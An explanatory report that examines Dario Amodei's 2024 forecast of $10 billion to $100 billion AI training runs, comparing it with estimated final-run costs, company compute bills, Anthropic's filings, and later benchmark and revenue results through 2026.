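# Dario Amodei's 2024 forecast of $10 billion to $100 billion AI training runs

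## What did Amodei forecast about training costs, and why?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In June 2024 he forecast that the cost of training a leading model, then about $100 million, would rise to $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or "maybe 2027". He was speaking in Oslo on the podcast In Good Company, hosted by Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Norges Bank Investment Management published the conversation on 26 June 2024 as *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic*.

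Amodei studied physics and then computational neuroscience before moving into AI. He worked at Baidu and Google and spent five years at OpenAI, where he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He left around the end of 2020 with several colleagues to found Anthropic. By the time of the interview, the company had about 600 employees and had raised a little over $8 billion, less than the $10 billion at the low end of his forecast for training a single model.

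### What a training run costs

A training run is a continuous process that uses many chips at once to teach a model from data. The chips run the model on a stretch of text, calculate how far off its next-word predictions were, and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output), then repeat this with more text. Analysts usually estimate the cost of a run by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run and the hourly rent per chip. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, 20,000 chips running for 100 days cost about $96 million, roughly Amodei's figure for the models of mid-2024. At the same rent, a $10 billion run would use about two million chips for 100 days.

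That price covers little beyond the run itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that training its V3 model would have cost $5.6 million with rented chips. Data Center Dynamics called the figure imprecise because DeepSeek did not rent the chips and did more than one run. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives listed other costs the figure left out: hundreds of earlier experiments, the fine-tuning that follows the main run, and inference, which means running the finished model for its users. The cost of the final run is therefore much smaller than the cost of developing a model. It is smaller still than the purchase price of a cluster, the large group of connected chips on which a run takes place, because a run occupies the cluster for months and the company keeps it for years.

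Amodei did not define his terms when he spoke to Tangen. He began with "the amount of funding for the models", which could mean several things, but immediately moved on to what "a model would cost" and then to "the training" of such models. He probably meant the cost of the final training run.

### The wording of the forecast

Amodei gave the figures when Tangen asked how far off artificial general intelligence was. He replied that he no longer thought of it as a single moment, because models were improving along a smooth curve. He said a model at the time cost $100 million to train, and some already in training cost "more like a billion". If spending rose to "10 or a hundred billion", which he thought would "happen in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027", and algorithms and chips kept improving too, he thought there was a good chance of models better than most people at most things.

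Tangen asked whether there would be a $10 billion model the next year. Amodei said only that training of models "of order" $10 billion "could start sometime in 2025".

The circulating transcript of the Norges Bank Investment Management episode is machine-generated and contains errors. It renders Anthropic as "Entropic" and Claude as "CLAWD", and it runs the speakers' lines together. For instance, it attributes to Amodei a remark that not many people can take part in such a race. ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* attributes the remark to Tangen, which fits better with what follows. The sums and years are more reliable, since reporters who covered the episode quoted the same ones.

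"Of order" is a physicist's phrase for a rough estimate. Amodei had used it two months earlier in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. In the passage that appears in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten*, he says the models of the day cost "of order $100 million" to train, give or take a factor of two or three. He used the phrase just as loosely with Tangen, describing Anthropic's $8 billion of funding as "of order" the $10 billion under discussion. On this usage, a run of order $10 billion could cost anything from a little over $3 billion to $30 billion.

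His words contain three claims that a later reader can check:

1. Runs costing about $1 billion were under way in mid-2024.
2. A run of order $10 billion would start in 2025.
3. Runs would reach $10 billion to $100 billion by 2027.

Amodei's claim about mid-2024 described the present. He was well placed to make it, though he could vouch directly only for his own company. For 2025, he said only that a run could start, and a model whose training starts late in one year comes out in the next. He qualified the final year in his last claim with "maybe", and because he said "10 or a hundred", a single $10 billion run would make that claim true.

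Press coverage lost much of this precision. ITPro began by saying that costs could reach $100 billion "over the next decade", a claim that couldn't be checked until the 2030s. Amodei's forecast covered the next three years, and ITPro quoted the correct years two paragraphs later. It also said $10 billion models would appear the following year, whereas Amodei had said their training might begin then. Tom's Hardware kept the dates but gave OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a $100 million model, although Amodei hadn't named any model.

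The bottom of Amodei's range was lower than the existing trend would have produced, and only the top was a bold forecast. Starting from $1 billion in 2024, a $10 billion run in 2027 requires costs to grow a little more than twofold a year, and a $100 billion run requires between four- and fivefold. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch AI, had already told Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, that costs were roughly tripling each year, which would give $27 billion in 2027. This gives some support to a reader in the forum thread for Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, who thought the forecast untestable and compared it to "covering all my bases" by predicting that the site would publish another article within six hours to a year, of between 400 and 40,000 words.

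The range is wide, but costs that stayed at $1 billion or $2 billion would still have refuted the forecast, and in mid-2024 many people expected roughly that. The claim about 2025 is more specific, though any verdict on it depends on how strictly it is read. A strict reading requires costs to rise tenfold in about a year, while the loosest reading of "of order" requires only a threefold rise, in line with the existing trend.

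### Why he expected costs to rise so far

The forecast rests on the scaling hypothesis, the view that models keep getting more capable as they grow larger and are trained with more data and computing power. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI systems trained with more computation, more data and "relatively simple algorithms" get better at "all kinds of cognitive tasks across the board".

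Amodei came to this view through experiments, as he told Patel in the August 2023 podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. His job at Baidu was to build the best speech recogniser he could, so he tried adding layers to the network, training it for longer and giving it more data, and found very consistent patterns. At first he assumed they were specific to speech. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same patterns in a video game and in robotics, and OpenAI's first GPT model persuaded him that they held for language, where the supply of data was enormous. He later co-wrote the 2020 paper on "scaling laws", as Willison (2025) recalls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

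The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, falls so regularly with scale that researchers can sometimes forecast it to several significant figures, Amodei told Patel. He could not say why, but he guessed that language has a few common patterns, such as nouns following verbs, and a long tail of rarer and subtler ones, and that each further order of magnitude of scale captures a little more of the tail. If he is right, this also explains why training gets so expensive, since steady progress requires multiplying the budget each time. Amodei granted that the curves were already starting to bend, but said the last small gains in prediction might be the valuable ones, the difference between a physics paper by Einstein and one by somebody else.

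The weakness in this reasoning is that scaling laws predict a model's loss, while customers pay for its abilities. Amodei said in the same conversation that specific abilities are very hard to predict, and that arithmetic or programming may arrive quite suddenly. He compared this to the weather, where only the averages are predictable. A company that commits $10 billion to a run is therefore assuming that a lower loss will bring abilities customers want, which the scaling laws don't show.

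Amodei expected spending to rise even as better chips and algorithms made training more efficient. When Tangen asked about Mistral, a French company that had produced some very efficient models, Amodei replied that the whole trade-off between cost and quality was improving, so developers could get more out of a small budget and even more out of a large one. When a dollar buys more capability, a company that wants the best model has more reason to spend the next dollar too. The figures in Meyer's article fit this. The compute behind the leading models was growing about fourfold a year and efficiency about 1.3-fold, so costs were tripling. The argument assumes that buyers will keep wanting the best model. If a cheaper one were good enough for nearly everything, developers might keep the savings instead of spending them on better models.

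Larger training runs also need more data. Amodei told the investor Anjney Midha in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) that if compute grows by a factor of *n*, the data and the size of the model should each grow by the square root of *n*. A hundred times the compute therefore requires ten times the data. A hundred times the money requires even more, because chips improve in the meantime and it buys more than a hundred times the compute. The internet does not grow tenfold in three years, and Amodei told Tangen that data was "a big bottleneck". He expected synthetic data, which AI models produce, to remove it.

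His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go. An earlier version had beaten the world champion. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and no human games, and it became better than any person by playing against itself for a very long time. Its own games were in effect its training data, and Amodei thought something analogous could work for language models. He did not tell Tangen what, and he had declined to give Patel details the year before. The rules of Go determine who has won, so every game gave the program a clear result to learn from. Mathematics and computer code allow a similar check, since a proof can be verified and a program can be run. The analogy is more doubtful for essays or business advice, which have no such definite test.

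Finally, Amodei reasoned that for some years the money for training has to come from investors who expect revenue later, because models earn revenue only after they are trained and deployed. He used this to explain to Tangen why chip companies were earning the most at that point. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was worth about $3 trillion, nearly twice the value of Tangen's fund, because companies like Anthropic were paying for clusters based on sales they expected to make later. Amodei said it was possible that "all of this will be a bust" if the models stopped improving and the companies that made them did worse than expected. He was not betting on that outcome, but he didn't think anyone knew. He also had capital to raise, and he was talking to the manager of one of the world's largest investment funds. When the conversation turned to Anthropic's own funds, he said the company was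 "always interested" in getting to the next level of scale.

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had described a limit on this kind of spending that he had not mentioned in Oslo. Data centres take a year or two to build and reserve, so Anthropic has to order compute before it has the revenue to pay for it. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and if that continued, it might in theory justify an order of $1 trillion. But if revenue then came to "even $800 billion", Amodei said, nothing on earth could keep the company from bankruptcy. Even someone who fully believes in the trend cannot afford to buy as though it were certain, and this limit matters most at the $100 billion end of his range.

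Amodei had also told Patel in 2023 that spending would rise if the economy were "left to itself", but that companies or governments might decide to go more slowly for the sake of safety. He said Anthropic would support such a slowdown.

### Earlier and later versions

Amodei made much the same forecast several times. He gave Midha his figures in August 2023, at a live event in San Francisco recorded for a16z's *AI Revolution* series. That same month, he told Patel only that spending on the largest models would rise by something like a factor of 100; the phrase "$10 billion training runs" in that interview is Patel's. He spoke with Klein in April 2024 and with the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024, in a five-hour interview that Marketing AI Institute summarised.

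| Conversation | Models of the day | Next step | Further ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midha, August 2023 | About $100 million, within a factor of 2 | Order of $1 billion in 2024 | Several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025 |
| Klein, April 2024 | Of order $100 million, within a factor of 2 or 3 | Close to $1 billion for models then in training | $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 |
| Tangen, June 2024 | $100 million | About $1 billion for some models then in training | Of order $10 billion could start in 2025; $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025 to 2027 |
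| Fridman, November 2024 | About $1 billion | A few billion in 2025 | Perhaps above $10 billion in 2026; $100 billion clusters by 2027 |

The early steps in Amodei's forecast change little between versions, though the date for $10 billion slips slightly. In 2023 he gave that figure as the optimistic end of what 2025 might bring. By November 2024 he thought it possible in 2026, with "a few billion" in 2025. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that "now we're getting to" $10 billion models.

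Amodei gave $100 billion as the cost of a model only in his conversation with Tangen. With Fridman, it was the price of the clusters that companies would aim to build by 2027. A cluster costs far more than a single run on it. If a company spreads the cost of a $100 billion cluster over four years and uses all of it for one three-month run, the run accounts for a sixteenth of the price, or a little over $6 billion, before electricity. That is of order $10 billion in Amodei's sense, so a $10 billion run may be a run on a $100 billion cluster. Amodei may also have been thinking of clusters when he spoke to Tangen, but he said that a model would cost that much. Taken literally, the top of that range is up to ten times the price of a single model that he gave Fridman five months later.

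## How does the forecast compare with what has been spent?

By December 2026, the most expensive training run that outside researchers had managed to price had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than the $10 billion run that Amodei thought could start in 2025. Total spending on compute, the computing power that companies use to build and run models, did grow about as fast as he expected. The verdict depends on what one counts as the cost of training, and there are five candidates:

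- final-run cost: the compute for the run that produced a released model
- research and development (R&D) compute: everything a company spends on computing in a year to build models, including experiments and failed runs
- total compute bill: R&D compute plus inference
- cluster price: what the chips and the building around them cost to buy
- compute commitments: contracts to buy or lease compute in future years

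Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, based on investor documents that journalists had seen. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest of the R&D money paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Final runs also made up a small share of R&D compute spending at Z.ai (12%) and MiniMax (23%), two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute when they went public.

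The R&D figure could therefore include a very large training run whose model was never released. Amodei's forecast would cover such a run, but estimates of the cost of final training runs would leave it out.

### A rival forecast from the same month

Three weeks before the Oslo interview came out, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) forecast in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They used three methods to estimate the training costs of up to 45 models, each among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

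Their main method multiplied the hours each chip ran by its depreciated price, then added networking and electricity. On this measure, costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Their second method, which used the price of renting the same chips in the cloud, gave similar growth of 2.6-fold a year but costs about twice as high. For four models, they also included the cost of experiments and research staff, with staff accounting for 29% to 49% of the total.

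The two forecasts assume nearly the same growth rate, but Amodei's $10 billion is ten times higher because he started from a higher cost. Cottier and colleagues used models that were already out, while Amodei used runs that he said were in progress. If costs double or triple each year, they grow by a factor of 8 to 27 in three years. A run that costs $100 million in 2024 then becomes one of $0.8 billion to $2.7 billion in 2027, and a run that costs $1 billion becomes one of $8 billion to $27 billion. The tenfold difference in starting cost affects the result more than the choice between doubling and tripling does.

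### What the largest runs have cost

The best-documented large run of mid-2024 produced OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the run probably began in May 2024, the month before Amodei's interview appeared, and ended in September. Epoch estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of $400 million to $500 million. Using the lowest value of all three gives $130 million, and using the highest gives $1.2 billion.

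Amodei's claim that some models in training in mid-2024 cost "more like a billion" dollars holds up reasonably well. That figure is probably about double what GPT-4.5 cost, but his wording was loose enough to allow for that, and he may have had another run in mind.

Amodei's forecast for 2025 does not match the cost of the training runs anyone has been able to price. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, the 2025 flagship of Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours and $490 million to train. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 had, according to Epoch AI. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database month by month. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. The chart uses depreciated hardware prices, and at cloud rents the record might be twice as high,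 which could bring it to about $1 billion, still far below $10 billion.

None of the five leading American developers (OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic) publishes the cost of its flagship training runs. Outsiders have had enough clues to estimate the cost of some runs at OpenAI and xAI, but there is no comparable estimate for the leading 2025 and 2026 models of the other three. Spending at Google and Meta is especially hard to estimate because they divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and other products, and Epoch AI could only guess the proportions.

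Google is also the company most likely to have done a large training run without outsiders knowing. Epoch estimated that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. A $10 billion run would have needed about two million chips for 100 days, which is most of the laboratory's chips even on the high estimate. A run of a little over $3 billion, the smallest that counts as "of order $10 billion", would have needed about 660,000 chips for the same period. Google could have done that, but there is no sign that it did.

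### What Anthropic's accounts rule out

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since disclosed its finances. On 26 October 2026 it published its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and on 2 November it added third-quarter results.

| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $2.3 billion |
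| January to September 2025 | $4.4 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion |

The half-year figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and the others from the research firm Sacra, and the two sets are consistent. Over nine months the expense rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and that Anthropic estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

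These totals limit how much any single run could have cost. Anthropic cannot have spent $10 billion on a run within the first nine months of 2025, when its whole compute bill was $4.4 billion, or within the first half of 2026. Epoch estimated a compute bill of $6.8 billion for all of 2025, according to Awesome Capital (2026). That estimate is consistent with the filing because it leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is between the amounts for the quarters before and after it.

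A $10 billion run spanning 2025 and 2026 is hardly more plausible. Anthropic spent about $13 billion on compute from July 2025 to June 2026, so the run would have taken about three-quarters of that and, after the cost of serving customers, left almost nothing for experiments. Even a $3 billion run would have cost more than two-thirds of what the company spent on compute in the first nine months of 2025.

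Anthropic's runs were probably much smaller. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, Anthropic's final runs in the first half of 2026 cost between $0.4 billion and $2 billion in total. The range is wide because "most" could mean anything over half of the bill. Anthropic may also divide its compute differently from the other companies.

The ceiling rose quickly after that. Anthropic spent about $15 billion on compute between April and September 2026, enough in principle for a $10 billion run. The ceiling applies only to Anthropic, which Epoch AI judged to be "almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025".

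Amodei may have been using "train" to cover more than the final run. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, he explained the industry's losses with an example in which a model cost $1 billion to train last year and the company is spending $10 billion on the next. He stressed that the numbers were stylised. $10 billion is far too high for a final run at Anthropic in early 2026, but it is realistic for the company's R&D compute over the year. If he was using "train" in this broader sense in Oslo, his forecast was much closer to the truth, although he spoke there of what "a model" would cost.

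### Yearly bills, clusters and commitments

On the broader measures, spending reached $10 billion roughly when Amodei forecast. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's compute spending started much lower, at $433 million in 2023, but has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You of Epoch in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

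The cost of computing clusters has also passed $10 billion. The cluster that trained GPT-4.5 contained chips worth $1.2 billion to $3 billion, at roughly $30,000 each. A one-gigawatt data centre now costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

At that price, a gigawatt costs a little over $10 billion a year if a company writes off the building and its chips over four years, which agrees with the $10 billion to $15 billion that Amodei gave Patel. A $10 billion run therefore needs one gigawatt for a year, or four gigawatts for three months. A $100 billion run over three months would need about 40 gigawatts. Amodei expected the whole industry to build 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027, so a $100 billion run won't be feasible by then unless runs become much longer.

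Anthropic's spending commitments are the largest figure and the least informative about training. They total $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure, according to the company's amended filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The contracts run from one to 20 years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and they cover inference as well as research. About $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). That averages roughly $105 billion a year, more than two and a half times the company's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026.

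| Measure | About $1 billion in mid-2024 | Of order $10 billion in 2025 | $10 billion to $100 billion by 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-run cost | Roughly right (GPT-4.5, $0.4–0.5 billion) | No known case (Grok 4, $0.5 billion) | Not yet, with a year left |
| Yearly R&D compute | Exceeded (OpenAI, $5 billion) | Reached (OpenAI, about $9 billion) | Almost certainly reached in 2026 (OpenAI) |
| Total compute bill | Exceeded (OpenAI, about $7 billion) | Reached (Anthropic, about $7 billion) | Reached (Anthropic, $18.8 billion in nine months) |
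| Cluster price | Exceeded (GPT-4.5's chips, $1.2–3 billion) | Probably reached | Reached ($38 billion per gigawatt) |
| Compute commitments | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Exceeded (Anthropic, $895.4 billion, for all uses) |

A $10 billion final run could still happen in 2027. In 2024, OpenAI's final runs took about 7% of its total compute bill. The same share of a $50 billion bill in 2026 would be $3.7 billion, and if the bill tripled again in 2027, it would be about $11 billion. This probably overstates the cost of a single run, because it combines all of a year's final runs and because the share seems to have fallen after 2024, judging by GPT-5. Cottier and colleagues' forecast of a run costing more than $1 billion by 2027 would require far less spending, perhaps only double the known record.

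### Did cheaper training make larger runs unnecessary?

There may have been no $10 billion run because developers found cheaper ways to make good models. Many investors drew that conclusion in January 2025, when the low cost of DeepSeek's models became news. Amodei replied in an essay that month that DeepSeek's V3 cost about what one would expect from the long-running fall in training costs. He repeated his view that companies put their savings into training better models, and added that they stop only when they run out of money.

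Amodei was right that companies would not keep the savings. OpenAI's R&D compute nearly doubled the year it released GPT-5, and Anthropic's total compute bill quadrupled the following year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern in the use of AI, where compute gets cheaper but demand grows faster, so total spending keeps rising.

But the extra money did not go into ever larger final runs, which is where the forecast had assumed it would go. GPT-5 is the clearest case, because it was a better model than GPT-4.5 but came from a smaller run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was getting more from post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run, and had not yet learned how to scale it up productively. Doing the same post-training on a larger model would have taken more time and compute, and competition gave OpenAI a reason not to wait. Epoch expected the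 company to return to larger runs with GPT-6, which has since come out, so runs may already be growing again.

Amodei has explained why a company might not spend everything on training. He told Patel that returns to scale are logarithmic, so each further dollar buys less improvement. In his example, a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute raises the share for training from 50% to 70%. Its model is then only 1.4 times as large, and the extra $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. The same reasoning applies within a research budget, where one giant run competes for money with hundreds of experiments that might make every later run more efficient.

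### Did the fear of buying too much hold companies back?

The other explanation is financial caution. Amodei warned that a $1 trillion order for compute could bankrupt Anthropic. Compute contracts last for years, so he put the full obligation in that example at $5 trillion. The order would ruin the buyer if growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, or if it came a year later than forecast. He told Patel that a careful company therefore buys "hundreds of billions, not trillions", and accepts that it may have too little compute if demand is strong.

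When compute runs short, training suffers first, because research gets only the compute that customers leave unused. Anthropic ran short in 2026. According to a filing passage quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, the company bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice that quarter, about half of its compute expense for the period, and such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. Kim concludes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI's Sam Altman had been right to buy aggressively and that Anthropic would suffer for underestimating demand.

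Anthropic's caution helps explain why it spent so little in 2025. It doesn't explain why there was no known $10 billion run anywhere, because OpenAI bought far more compute than Anthropic did and still used a smaller training run for GPT-5 than for the model before it. Most of Anthropic's compute still went to R&D in mid-2026, so serving customers had not crowded out research there.

Anthropic has since taken on much more of the risk that Amodei described. According to Rubio-Licht, the company warns in its filing that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations, and that much of its revenue does not come from long-term contracts. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. At the price range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share sale would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion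 before expenses. The proceeds would cover six or seven months of its average commitments up to 2030.

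## Did the forecasts about abilities and the economy come true?

Amodei saw "a good chance" that by 2027 models costing $10 billion or more, with better algorithms and chips, would be better than most humans at most things. By December 2026, AI models were better than most people at exam questions and mathematics, and probably at much computer work compared with an average adult, but not at whole jobs. AI companies' revenue has grown about as fast as he suggested, but most of his other economic guesses are about years still to come.

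### What "most humans at most things" could mean

In the Norges Bank Investment Management interview, Amodei compared AI models to people at different levels of education and expertise. He said the models of mid-2024 knew about as much as early undergraduates or interns, and he expected the next ones to approach advanced undergraduates or graduates. The next level up was strong professionals, and the top level was a Nobel-winning scientist or the head of drug discovery at a large pharmaceutical company. He compared this progress to a child growing up, who doesn't become intelligent on any one day.

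The comparison has a weakness, because a model that passes a graduate exam often can't do what a first-year student can, while a person who passes it nearly always can.

"Better than most humans at most things" is well below the top of this scale, but Amodei didn't tell Tangen which things he meant. An earlier forecast shows why that matters. In 2023 he told Patel that within about three years it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In February 2026 Patel agreed that this had come true, but he was disappointed because he had assumed such a system would also automate large parts of office work.

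In the same conversation Amodei said models had advanced roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", and were beginning to do doctoral and professional work. He also said he did not believe "we're basically at AGI".

### Exams and mathematics

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model scored 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A specialist would struggle with most questions outside their own field, so models passed "most humans" on this kind of test some time ago.

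AI models have also passed most mathematicians in mathematics, with results that belong at the top of Amodei's scale. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*, Live Science, September 2026). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also cites a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists results on two open problems in black hole physics and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took the model 30 hours.

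Results in other sciences are more mixed. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-grade the answers to leading physics tests and found that the tests had little room left to measure further improvement. In materials science, *FrontierMat* (2026) includes 129 problems that none of the general-purpose models tested could solve. Few people could even start on those problems, so the failures count against a claim comparing models with top professionals, but not against one comparing them with most humans.

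Amodei's explanation for the strength in mathematics is that its results can be verified. He told Patel he was very confident about tasks of this kind, such as code, and slightly less confident about writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method. He thought skills learned on verifiable tasks were already carrying over to the others. Paid work is a good test of this, because a client's satisfaction is much harder to verify than a proof.

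### Paid work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on jobs that people had been paid to do. They bought past work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and kept 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours (mean 28.9) and cost a median of $200 (mean $633). An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

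In October 2025 the best agent's pass rate on projects was 2.5%. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise came from a better test setup, which gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

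That is still less than half, so models are not yet better than professionals at most freelance projects. But Amodei compared models with most humans, and most humans cannot model an engagement ring in 3D or animate an advertisement. Fable 5.2 would probably do better than a randomly chosen adult on a large majority of these projects. Mazeika and colleagues did not make that comparison because they wanted to know whether AI could replace the person a client would hire.

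The index's results also show that a student is a poor comparison for AI. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people a long time than on shorter ones. They finished some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at tasks a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

A job requires more than completing a series of projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of general ability.

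Patel had a similar complaint. He said models did perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking good clips from a transcript, and he still hired people for it because a person learns his tastes over six months and a model does not. Amodei answered that a model can take in about a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that this might be enough for most purposes. He gave roughly even odds that within one to three years a model would match a video editor with six months on the job. His answer is most persuasive for programming, where the code records most of what a newcomer has to learn, and less so for the many jobs where nobody has written that down.

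AI is further from being able to do physical work. Mazeika and colleagues left it out, along with projects that require dealing with people. Fable 5.2 scores 64.9% on a robotics test, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, but the robots are simulated. If "most things" includes nursing, cooking and repairing roofs, the forecast has not come true and looks unlikely to by the end of 2027.

### Easy questions

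Kelly and colleagues looked for failures on questions that most people find easy. They wrote 544 of them, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

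Much of that fall may just be small error rates adding up, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. Models also score lower on the exam than they would on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

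The best models answer a single easy question about as well as anyone could ask. But in a long job, one misread picture can spoil all the work that follows, and an employer has to pay someone to check. This probably explains part of the gap between the exam results and Hong's.

### Did the ability cost less than he assumed?

No outside estimate puts the cost of a training run above about a tenth of the $10 billion Amodei assumed, so the abilities described above may have cost much less to reach. But there is no outside estimate for Fable 5.2, and any saving applies to the final training run, not to the research effort as a whole.

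Some of the cost has also moved from training to use. In Oslo, Amodei described ability as something a company buys once, when it trains the model. The best models now also generate long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it every time. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which an average task took Fable 5.2 45 minutes and cost $26.54. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) judged the model competitive only at its high-effort setting, where it is very expensive.

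Such prices can still be lower than what a person charges. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each freelance project. If every attempt had used the full $150, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget comes to about $360 per acceptable result, which is well under the average freelancer's price but above the median. Neither figure includes the wages of whoever checks which results are acceptable.

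### Revenue

Tangen asked what AI would do for productivity, and Amodei answered with a revenue forecast. He said AI companies' revenues had been growing roughly tenfold a year, so "you can imagine" them reaching hundreds of billions of dollars in two to three years (mid-2026 to mid-2027), and even trillions, which no company has ever earned.

Anthropic's growth was the model for this. Amodei told Patel that its revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. These figures are yearly rates at the end of each year, not totals. If the rate grew tenfold each year from $100 million at the end of 2023, it would reach about $30 billion in mid-2026 and $300 billion in mid-2027.

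Anthropic's revenue was ahead of that line two years after the interview. It was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of $46 billion, and $17 billion in the third, a yearly rate of $68 billion. Nolan reported revenue of $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025, so it had grown about twelvefold in a year.

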